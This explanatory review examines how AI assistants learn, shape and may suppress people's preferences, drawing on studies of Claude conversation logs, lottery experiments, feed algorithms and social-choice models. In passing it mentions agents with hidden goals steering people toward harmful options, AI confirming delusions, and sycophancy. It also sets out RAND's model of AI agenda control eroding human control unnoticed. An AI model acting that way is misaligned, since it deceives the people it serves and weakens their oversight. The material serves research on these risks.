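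People with unusual tastes are likely to lose the most. In Castro and colleagues' model, they benefit least from the AI. In Park and colleagues' model, an AI that asks no questions plans every trip to suit the majority. People with unusual tastes also depend more on restaurants and shops that survive on few customers.

### The case for letting the machine choose

Many choices aren't worth much thought. Dana may care a lot about seeing an old friend and hardly at all about where they eat. If an assistant picks the restaurant, she gives up a choice she hardly valued and has more time for the friend. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that a driverless taxi would be useless if passengers had to specify every action on the way. People often can't specify every step in advance, so an agent is useful because it can choose how to reach a goal they set. The paper also acknowledges that this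 autonomy reduces human control and creates new risks.

People have always deferred to doctors, waiters, travel agents and friends who know about food. Sharma and colleagues, who set out to measure harm, don't consider deference harmful in itself. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes her understanding of her own health, but this doesn't work against the patient if the doctor does what the patient would consider best. They take a similar view of lost skills, since someone who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where she wants.

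Without an AI, advertisements, reviews or habit would still influence Dana's choice. To show that the assistant harms her, a critic has to show that its influence is worse than theirs.

A good recommendation can help someone discover a preference. People can't ask for a dish they have never heard of, but they may love it when an assistant suggests a Burmese restaurant. An AI can also help people express preferences they already have. Someone who has put off asking her manager for shorter hours may finally do so once she has a decent draft of the email.

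These arguments refute any general claim that AI influence on people's choices is harmful. They don't justify agents with hidden goals, such as those that steered people toward harmful options in Sabour and colleagues' experiment. The comparison with doctors is also imperfect. Doctors train in medical ethics and answer to professional bodies, and patients can get a second opinion from someone who thinks differently, whereas a single AI model may advise millions of people. The argument about unimportant choices applies only if those are the choices people hand over to AI, which researchers can partly check using records of real conversations.

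### What is there to suppress?

Slovic's research on constructed preferences makes harm harder to define. If someone has no view about pension funds until an assistant asks, the assistant hasn't suppressed or changed a preference.

Kanwal and Tran accept that people form preferences through interaction, including with the tools and questions meant to measure them. Since an AI can't avoid influencing this process, they argue that designers should govern the influence instead of treating preferences as fixed targets.

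Part of their answer is that preferences have layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Dana may have no opinion about any fund but still firmly want to retire at 60 and object to arms manufacturers. If an assistant doesn't ask about this and steers her into a fund that invests in weapons, it has kept an existing wish out of the decision. The answer works less well for tastes, because whether Dana likes Thai or Italian food doesn't depend on a deeper value.

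For cases like that, Kanwal and Tran look at how preferences develop over time. They propose five constraints on an AI's influence.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI doesn't create too much conflict between the layers of a person's preferences |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she approves of how things went |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far from where they would have been under some baseline |
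| Epistemic integrity | The AI doesn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When the AI is unsure what she wants, it preserves her options |

Bounded influence comes closest to solving the problem. Let Δ(t) be the distance, at time t, between the preferences she would be expected to have with the AI and those she would have under the baseline. The AI must stay within two limits:

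Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Suppose that without an assistant Dana would choose Thai over Italian on 60 percent of Fridays. With one, the figure falls to 55 percent in the first week, 50 in the second and 45 in the third. The gaps are 5, 10 and 15 points, which add up to 30. If B is 40 and δ is 20, this influence is acceptable. Dana doesn't need to have had a settled taste at the start, because the calculation compares two possible futures, one with the assistant and one without.

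Under this formula, if Dana stays at 45 percent for a fourth week, the total rises to 45 and breaks the limit, even though her taste has stopped changing. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences shift, but it limits how far they are from the baseline, so a sudden 15-point jump is as acceptable as a gradual one. Measuring the change from week to week would fix this.

Choosing the baseline is a more serious difficulty. Without the assistant, Dana might have followed advertisements, or a friend who loves Italian food and would have influenced her just as much. Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and for a teaching system it might be a human tutor. They also admit that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person is already on a harmful path, as in addiction.

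Reflective endorsement doesn't settle whether an AI's influence was harmful, because the person judges the AI by preferences it helped to form. Requiring endorsement can detect influence that people regret, but in Dean and Morgenstern's model, a viewer whose taste had shifted completely to horror comedies might approve of every recommendation that caused the shift. Inner coherence is a similarly incomplete test. If Dana's long hours conflict with her commitment to her family, an AI could reduce the conflict by helping her work less or by making her care less about her family.

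Kanwal and Tran also discuss a stricter rule from Carroll and colleagues, which allows an AI policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences in the model. Doing nothing always passes, so an AI following the rule would probably do nothing much of the time. Kanwal and Tran concede that to avoid this, someone has to judge which changes in a person count as improvements, and they don't claim that their five constraints are the only correct ones.

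Their answer therefore holds only in a weaker form. When a preference is constructed, researchers can still measure how much an AI influenced it, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did with 50 analysts. But the size of an influence doesn't show that it did harm. An influence is harmful only if something else is wrong with it, such as that it relied on a false belief or overrode a deeper commitment.

### Beliefs, values and actions in 1.5 million conversations

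Sharma and colleagues used a similar idea of harm in a study of real conversations. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. By values they mean lasting principles, so a passing wish for Thai food wouldn't count.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above conservation when that isn't her real view, which would distort her value judgment. Or she might ask it to draft a public comment because she is short of time, and submit a text that misrepresents her position, which would distort her action. The distorted action is close to a misstatement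 of her preferences, while the distorted value judgment is an inauthentic change in them.

A chat rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to such a distortion. They used 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model rated the rest. The table combines the researchers' definitions of the severe level with the approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

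| What could be distorted | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or fabricates information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

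About 3 percent of conversations had some potential to distort actions, but most of these were mild. The mild level includes questions that people also ask their friends, such as "should I send this now?"

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5 percent of those on health. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of use. The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude to write code.

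The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found such signs for beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048 percent), for actions in about 270 (0.018 percent), and for value judgments in none. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message have little reason to tell the chatbot, and people whose values have shifted may not feel any regret.

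In the conversations that could have distorted people's actions, people typically asked what to say or do and accepted the answer with little objection. Anthropic describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. This looks more like delegation than giving in to social pressure, though we can't tell from a log whether they had preferences they didn't mention.

### Why people rate these conversations highly

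Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own, but people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

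High ratings don't prove that people were content to be misled. A user who asks for a finished message and gets one has reason to be pleased, and the message may be what she wanted to say. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. But the lower ratings after regret suggest that immediate approval is a poor guide to what people endorse later. This matters if developers train assistants on immediate approval.

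The researchers tested a *preference model*, a program that learns which replies people prefer and that developers use to train assistants. They took 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and had Claude write 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies the preference model scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones. Training with this model would therefore do little to discourage such replies, at least on these artificial prompts.

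The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Users may have begun to discuss more personal matters, or different users may have started leaving ratings, but these explanations can't be separated using the data. The figures also may not apply to newer models. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance.

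### Do people hand over only small things?

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined what people ask Claude to do. The Stanford researchers designed the questions, and Anthropic ran them on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April 25 to May 9, 2026. A model rated how hard each task would be to undo, who would see the result, and how much damage a mistake could do.

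People delegated consequential or high-stakes tasks in about 37 percent of all conversations covered by Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The paper reports a share of over half, but that figure excludes the 34 percent of conversations that had no task to rate. Of the conversations with a task to rate, 20 percent were trivial, 24 percent had moderate stakes, 44 percent were "consequential" and 12 percent were high-stakes. The "consequential" category includes tasks such as carefully wording an email to a client. High-stakes tasks, such as legal filings, made up about 8 percent of all conversations.

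"Delegating" may also be too strong a word, since the human led and the AI assisted in 72 percent of conversations. The AI worked largely or entirely on its own in 18 percent. It took this larger role in 59 percent of conversations about making presentations, but only 5 percent of those about personal medical guidance. People used the output unchanged in 21 percent of trivial tasks and 13 percent of high-stakes ones. These differences support the view that people mostly hand over work when mistakes would do little harm.

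However, leading the conversation doesn't guarantee that a person's own preference decides the outcome. The 50 analysts also directed their agents but usually took the agent's option. Shao and colleagues found that people reworked or criticized the output less on high-stakes tasks than on consequential ones, and more often just asked for explanations.

Their results also fit Castro and colleagues' assumption that people explain more when they care more. Requests were generally vague, averaging 2.74 on a six-point scale of precision. They were 21 percent more precise for high-stakes tasks than for trivial ones, and the conversations were nearly twice as long.

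About half of all conversations ran into some difficulty. An incomplete request was at least part of the cause in 61 percent of these, or about 30 percent of all conversations. The missing detail could have been a preference, a fact or a file. Most users responded actively, for example by correcting the AI. Others left the problem to the AI by giving a curt command or selecting "no preference". As with Kim and colleagues' diners, we can't tell from their responses whether these users really had no preference.

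### What chat logs cannot show

Chat logs record what people type, not what they privately want, so they can't show how often people suppress their preferences. They also include no comparison group of people who made the same decision without an AI.

A model that reads the logs may even invent preferences. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of asking Claude to infer every user's attitude to running. Claude might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is sedentary. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one. Both conversation studies reduced this risk by allowing ratings such as "none" or "not applicable". The appendix also warns that Claude's summaries of groups of conversations tend to overstate harm, so they are a poor basis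 for estimating how common it is.

The checks on the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study were fairly weak. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, and confusing moderate with severe would count as agreement. Small errors matter a great deal when severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated 1 conversation in 10,000 as having severe potential to distort actions, those mistakes would make up 60 percent of the reported severe cases.

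Shao and colleagues tested each of their categories on ten conversations from a public dataset, and reworded their instructions until the model got all ten right. Passing this test doesn't show how well the instructions work on other conversations. For privacy reasons, they couldn't check the ratings against the Claude conversations.

Rates per conversation also aren't rates per person. If everyone had 500 conversations a year, each with the same 1 in 6,000 chance of severe potential to distort actions, about 8 percent of people would have at least one such conversation in a year. If the same few people have them repeatedly, far fewer people are affected, but each of them much more seriously. Neither study followed individuals across conversations, and both left out people who use Claude through agents such as Claude Code.

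### When a group chooses from an AI's list

An AI can weaken the control that a council, company or electorate has over its decisions without changing what any member says or wants. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyze this for the research organization RAND in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. Their model is based on *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. When five people vote by majority, any three of them form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

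Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people can lose control. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people take part. If software replaces two of five voters but gets no vote itself, two of the remaining three people can decide. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power. If they take over two of the five votes, only one of the ten possible three-voter majorities is all human. In *AI agenda control*, an AI shapes which options reach the people who decide, even without a vote.

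A small example shows how powerful agenda control can be. Dana and two friends will vote on where to eat.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Thai | Italian | Mexican |
| Ben | Italian | Mexican | Thai |
| Chloe | Mexican | Thai | Italian |

If their assistant offers Thai and Italian, Thai wins by two votes to one. If it offers Italian and Mexican, Italian wins, and if it offers Mexican and Thai, Mexican wins. By choosing the shortlist, the assistant can produce any of the three results, even though everyone votes honestly and the majority decides. Preferences don't always form a circle like this, but even when one restaurant would beat each of the others, the assistant can stop it from winning by leaving it out.

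Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Membership matters as well as size because the single minimal coalition that decides everything in the model's end state could also be a small group of humans. When the assistant controls the agenda, any two of the three friends can still outvote the third, so researchers will see the assistant's power only if they also count whoever decides what goes on the list. The model shows how people could lose control, but it isn't evidence that they have.

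In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says such a loss might feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier. He suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. But the override rate would miss agenda control almost entirely, because Dana and her friends can't vote for a restaurant they never see.

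## Should an AI ask people what they want or watch what they choose?

Dana's assistant can find out what food she likes by asking her or by looking at where she has eaten. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, because what people say often fails to predict what they do. Recommender systems also rely mostly on behavior, because they collect far more clicks than survey answers. But AI agents can now act on a paragraph of ordinary English, which makes asking more practical than it used to be.

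In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, the economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared asking people what they want with watching what they choose. They measured tastes for risk using lotteries with real money at stake.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

In the experiment, 267 adults in the United States first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Some pairs were easy, for example because one lottery was better in every way. Others were hard, with similar average payoffs and more possible outcomes. Each participant then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them among similar lotteries. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their earlier choices. Finally, they made their own choices from 13 new pairs.

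For each participant, Ellis and Huang set up two agents using the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. One received the participant's first 13 choices, and the other received only the prompt the participant had written. Each agent predicted the participant's choices in the 13 new pairs and was scored on the share it got right. Participants had a reason to write carefully, because an agent's pick could determine their bonus. They didn't know that the agents would be scored against their new choices, so they had no reason to make those choices match what they had written.

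| What the AI knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from hard pairs, or from pairs that test for a well-known inconsistency. Easy pairs were less useful, presumably because most people choose the same option.

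The AI got 71 percent right with the prompt and 74 percent with the choices. This difference is statistically significant but amounts to less than half a lottery out of 13. It looks larger when compared with the gains over the 65 percent that the AI got right without knowing anything about the person, which were 6 points with the prompt and 9 with the choices.

The design also helped the agent that saw choices, because the new pairs resembled the old ones. Five were slightly altered versions, two were old pairs with prizes ten times as large, and the other six tested for the same inconsistency with different probabilities. Similarly, Dana's last ten dinners would help an assistant choose her eleventh but would be little help in choosing her a hotel, whereas "I can't stand noise" applies to both.

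Words can convey a taste for risk well enough, so the low score for prompts seems to come from what people wrote. An agent that read only Claude's description of a participant did about as well as one that saw the participant's choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for participants' own prompts. However, when Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its descriptions did no better than participants' prompts.

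### A taste that is hard to put into words

Some of the lotteries tested for an inconsistency named after the economist Maurice Allais, who described it in 1953. The table uses one set of probabilities from the experiment, with illustrative prizes of $30 and $40.

| Lottery | Chance of $40 | Chance of $30 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 25% | 75% |
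| D | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Many people prefer A to B because the $30 is certain, but prefer D to C because the chances are similar and the prize is bigger. Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow this combination. According to the theory, a person values a lottery by multiplying what each prize is worth to her, u, by its probability. If getting nothing is worth zero, preferring A to B means that

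u($30) > 0.8 × u($40)

Dividing both sides by four gives

0.25 × u($30) > 0.2 × u($40)

which means that she should prefer C to D. In other words, C and D are what she would face if she had to win a 1-in-4 draw before receiving A or B. The draw is the same in both cases, so it shouldn't affect which one she wants.

Participants had four opportunities to reverse a preference in this way or in the opposite direction. A quarter never did, about half did so once or twice, and 23 percent did so three or four times. For people with no reversals, predictions from the prompt were about 77 percent accurate, and predictions from earlier choices were about 78 percent accurate. Each reversal lowered the prompt's accuracy by about 4.1 percentage points and the earlier choices' accuracy by about 2.6. By this estimate, for someone with four reversals, an agent would correctly predict 61 percent of choices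 from her prompt and 68 percent from her earlier choices.

Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more to explain. Someone who follows expected utility theory needs to describe only how much she values larger prizes, but someone who picks A and D must also describe how she treats probabilities. "I prefer a sure thing" accurately explains her first choice but doesn't help with the second, where neither lottery is sure. An agent that sees both choices can learn the pattern even if she has never noticed it.

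Carelessness also produces reversals, since a person who picks at random will reverse her preference half the time. But random choices are hard to predict from any source, which should make the gap between the two agents smaller, so carelessness alone doesn't easily explain why the gap grew.

### Picking the less accurate method

The agent that saw choices was more accurate for 46 percent of participants, and the agent that read the prompt was more accurate for 28 percent. They tied for the rest. Before making the new choices, participants had decided which of the two sources to give to an agent acting for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the more accurate source, which is not significantly better than chance. Those who picked their prompt expected it, on average, to do better, but it did worse. Those who picked their earlier choices were right, on average, that these would do better,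 but they greatly overestimated the advantage.

This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems. The average gap was less than half a lottery, so for many participants luck must have decided which agent did better, and nobody could have foreseen the result.

People can also be wrong about why they choose as they do. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, asked 50 people which of two imaginary emails they would rather have an AI draft. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency didn't. A rule that weighted the factors as participants had ranked them predicted 57.7 percent of choices, compared with 58.9 percent for equal weights and 61.3 percent for weights based on behavior. The mistake was modest, though, because participants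 ranked urgency only slightly above effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18 (1 is most important and 4 is least).

### When people choose what they don't want

Both experiments scored predictions against what people chose. This favors predictions based on choices and assumes that people want what they pick. That assumption is reasonable for someone calmly comparing two lotteries, but less so for someone still watching videos at one in the morning.

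*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. The guest's preferences are inconsistent because an impulsive self wants the next chip and a thoughtful self wants to stop.

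Their model applies this idea to someone watching videos. After each video, there is a probability q that she still wants more on reflection. Once she has had enough, each video has a probability p of drawing her into the next one anyway. A video is worth v to her on average while she still wants to watch, and nothing afterwards. The time it takes would be worth W if she spent it elsewhere. This gives

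average videos per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

She anticipates her weakness, so she doesn't open the app if the net benefit would be negative. The table shows the formulas' results for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better videos | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
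| More tempting videos | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more tempting videos | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only how long people watch will record similar gains from better videos and more tempting ones. If it keeps making videos more tempting, sessions will grow longer until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform is trying only to make its users happy, so it can make this mistake without being greedy.

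In the model, the thoughtful self's preferences are the real ones, which is open to dispute. Someone who resolves to watch only documentaries may be wrong about what will do her good after a hard day. Even in the model, temptation isn't always bad, because videos that are harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable on reflection.

### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Evidence from social media suggests that what people engage with differs from what they say they want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, based largely on predicted engagement such as replies and retweets. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts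 they followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Their answers measured preferences about content, much of it political, rather than ordinary tastes.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility toward political opponents. Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it.

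Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's 20 or so tweets by that user's answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. A feed based on what people ask for could therefore reinforce their existing views. Nobody used the new feed, and about half of the tweets in the pool had come from the engagement algorithm, so a feed in actual use might turn out differently.

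People may also give answers that make them look good. To reduce the pressure to do so, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, had 20 young adults put together a news feed for an imaginary person. Their feeds were of higher quality than one that maximized engagement. But the researchers had selected participants whose behavior differed from their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common such differences are.

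In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran a larger experiment to test what happens when people receive what they would ideally want. They first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They then trained models to predict both answers from people's responses to other articles, and used the models to recommend one article to each new participant. Among the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of recommendation differed, 52 percent chose to read the article when it matched their actual preferences, compared with 40 percent when it matched their ideal ones.

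After reading one article, people with an "actual" recommendation reported more enjoyment (4.02 against 3.52 on a 7-point scale). People with an "ideal" one felt more strongly that reading it had made them better off (3.91 against 3.20), and said they would pay more for the service. These are immediate reactions to a single article, and some people may have felt they ought to value the "ideal" one. The experiment also shows that asking and watching can work together. The models inferred new users' ideals from their responses to articles, but could do so only because the researchers had asked other people about theirs.

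### A reply is not a follow

Some kinds of behavior reveal more about people's values than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, in autumn 2024. They compared the values people said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. People's own values correlated positively with those in posts from accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those in posts the algorithm promoted (−0.15).

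Both figures concern choices people had made, since the algorithm learns from engagement. The difference may come from how it weighs different kinds of engagement. The posts people liked or reposted generally matched their values, while those they replied to matched much less well, probably because people often reply to object. X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. This explanation is tentative because the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the algorithm's selection also matched Republicans' values slightly, though it still conflicted with Democrats'.

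Even a deliberate choice depends on what was on offer. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, models a recommendation as a bonus added to a title's appeal to a viewer. Suppose Dana values one film at 5 and another at 4, and a recommendation adds 2. If Netflix recommends the second film, she picks it, because 4 + 2 is more than 5. A system that treats her choice as her preference will rank the second film above the first, even though she likes the first more.

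Defaults and habits create the same problem. Someone who never changed a pre-selected pension fund may not have wanted it, and Dana may have eaten at the same café for years because it was the only one near her office. Recommendations can also change the taste a system is meant to learn. Dean and Morgenstern show that a system can work out a person's original preferences from her reactions, but only under certain conditions.

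### Which source for which wish?

To learn someone's attitude to risk, it seems better to start by watching a few well-chosen decisions than by asking, especially if the person's choices follow no simple rule. But the results may not stay valid for long. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 358 measures of risk preference and found that people's descriptions of their own risk-taking were more stable over time than their behavior in tests. Someone's lottery choices may therefore be a poor basis for investing her savings for 30 years, even if they predict what she will pick 20 minutes later.

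The choice between asking and watching is less clear for tastes. A record of films someone chose freely and enjoyed is good evidence, but a new user has no record. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) reports that a language model given only written descriptions of people's tastes did about as well as standard methods that used items they liked. An assistant could therefore begin with what Dana says about food and rely more on her choices as they accumulate.

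How the system asks also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), when participants were interviewed about what they wanted, they preferred the resulting feed 48 percent of the time and a baseline feed 29 percent of the time. When people filled in a structured form instead, their preferences were split almost evenly.

The case for asking is strongest for long-term aims and values. Dana will retire only once, so an assistant can't learn her preferred retirement age from repeated choices. Her daily spending may also reflect impulses she wants help resisting. What she says may be partly wishful, but her behavior alone can't show whether she has given up a goal or is failing to reach it.

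### When words and choices disagree

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the agent that saw choices and the agent that read the prompt disagreed on about a quarter of the new lotteries. Each pair had only two options, so one agent was right each time they disagreed. Their overall scores imply that the agent that saw choices was right in about 56 percent of these cases. When the agents agreed, they were right about 80 percent of the time. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign that the system's prediction is unreliable, and neither choices nor prompts are reliable enough to decide which prediction is right.

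When what people say they want conflicts with their past behavior, current models differ in which they follow. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both sources, Claude followed the prompt in 67 percent of conflicts and GPT-5.4 did so in 49 percent. Two assistants with the same information about Dana could make different choices for her, and she might never learn that her words and her past behavior conflicted.

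No experiment here tested a rule for resolving such conflicts, but it seems reasonable for a specific instruction about the present decision to override past choices. If Dana asks for Thai food tonight, the AI should book a Thai restaurant, even if Dana has chosen Italian ten times before. The lottery experiment isn't evidence against this, because its prompts were general descriptions that people wrote before seeing the new lotteries.

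When a person's general statement about what she wants conflicts with her past behavior, the system should first check whether she chose that behavior freely and with some thought. It should give little weight to a default she never changed or a video that started by itself. If the conflict remains and the decision matters, it should describe the conflict to her and ask which to follow. For small decisions, where asking would take more effort than it saves, it can follow her choices on matters of taste and her words on long-term aims, and prefer options that are easy to undo.

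Suppose Dana has said she wants to eat less meat but has ordered steak three Fridays in a row. Her AI assistant could ask once whether she still wants to cut down and, until she answers, book restaurants that serve both steak and good vegetarian food. It shouldn't drop the goal without telling her or remove every steakhouse from her list.

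## How does an AI decide which questions to ask?

Before booking Friday's dinner, Dana's assistant could ask her about the cuisine, the price, the noise or how far she is willing to walk. Her answers would help it choose a restaurant, but answering takes time. Decision theory has a standard procedure for choosing which questions to ask. The assistant assigns a probability to each thing she might want, asks the question with the highest expected value, updates the probabilities when she answers, and stops when another question wouldn't be worth her time.

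### Four cuisines and two questions

Suppose Dana is equally likely to want Thai, Japanese, Italian or Mexican food. The usual measure of the assistant's uncertainty is *entropy*, which in bits is −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ), where each p is the probability that she wants one of the cuisines. The numerator of Matz and colleagues' diversity score has the same formula. Entropy is 2 bits here and falls to 0 when the assistant is certain. A question's *expected information gain* is the entropy before she answers minus the average entropy afterwards.

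"Would you like Asian food?" splits the four equally likely cuisines two and two. Either answer reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, so the question yields 1 bit of information. "Would you like Thai?" splits them one and three. A yes, which has a 1 in 4 chance, leaves no uncertainty, while a no leaves three cuisines, or 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, so this question yields only 0.81 bits.

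Real answers are rarely so clear-cut. Suppose the assistant asks whether she wants something spicy, and expects a yes from 90 percent of people who want Thai, 70 percent of those who want Mexican and 20 percent of the rest. After a yes, Bayes' rule multiplies each cuisine's probability by the matching percentage and rescales the results to total 100 percent. Thai rises to 45 percent and Mexican to 35, while Japanese and Italian fall to 10 each. Half of all diners would say yes, just as with the question about Asian food, but this question yields only 0.30 bits because either answer leaves all four cuisines possible.

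### What an answer is worth

Information helps Dana only if it leads to a better booking. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the *value of information* of a question a as

V(a | h) = E[ max over y of E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max over y of E(U(y) | h)

Here h is the conversation so far, o is the user's answer, y is an action the assistant could take, and U(y) is how much the user would value that action. The formula averages the best outcome the assistant can expect after hearing each possible answer, then subtracts the best outcome it can expect without asking.

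Suppose the right cuisine is worth 1 to Dana and any other is worth 0. Without asking, the assistant has a 25 percent chance of choosing correctly. The table compares the two opening questions, assuming that any second question is also yes-or-no and that the assistant chooses it well.

| Opening question | Information | Chance of the right cuisine after one question | After two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
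| Asian food? | 1 bit | 50% | 100% |
| Thai? | 0.81 bits | 50% | 75% |

If the assistant can ask only one question, the two are worth the same, even though the one that splits the possibilities evenly yields more information. The extra information helps only when another question follows. Because a question's value can depend on the next one, it is also harder to know when to stop. Suppose the burden of answering each question takes 0.3 away from Dana's gain. No single question is worth asking, because it gains her only 0.25. But two questions gain her 0.75 and take away only 0.6, so an assistant that looks only one question ahead will stop too early.

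A question whose answer can't change the booking has no decision value, however informative it is. If the only free table is in a food hall that serves all four cuisines, the assistant will book it whatever she says. Asking which cuisine she wants would yield the full 2 bits of information but waste her time.

Conversely, suppose 2 percent of diners have a severe peanut allergy. Asking about it yields only 0.14 bits of information on average, because nearly everyone says no. But if picking the wrong cuisine counts as a loss of 1 and serving peanuts to an allergic diner counts as a loss of 100, asking could prevent an expected loss of 2, while a question about cuisine could prevent a loss of at most 1.

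### Letting a language model write the questions

These calculations need a list of possible tastes and a probability for each, which nobody has for a request such as "find me something good to read". In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) tested a method they call *generative active task elicitation*, which needs neither. They gave GPT-4, now an old OpenAI model, a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative but easy to answer. The model didn't explicitly calculate how useful any question would be.

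The researchers tested the method on 388 people, with 20 to 30 for each combination of task and method. The three tasks concerned tastes in online articles, moral judgments about when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and beliefs about which email addresses are valid. Each participant spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions and then judged a set of test cases, such as 16 articles. GPT-4 predicted these judgments from the conversation.

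For the main baseline, other participants spent the same amount of time writing a paragraph about their preferences. For articles, two more groups labeled existing articles as interesting or not. A method scored higher if GPT-4 gave a higher probability to the answers people actually gave, and if it reached that probability in fewer minutes. Open-ended questions outperformed every baseline on articles and emails, and did about as well as written paragraphs on the moral cases. On emails, however, they were not significantly better than asking nothing.

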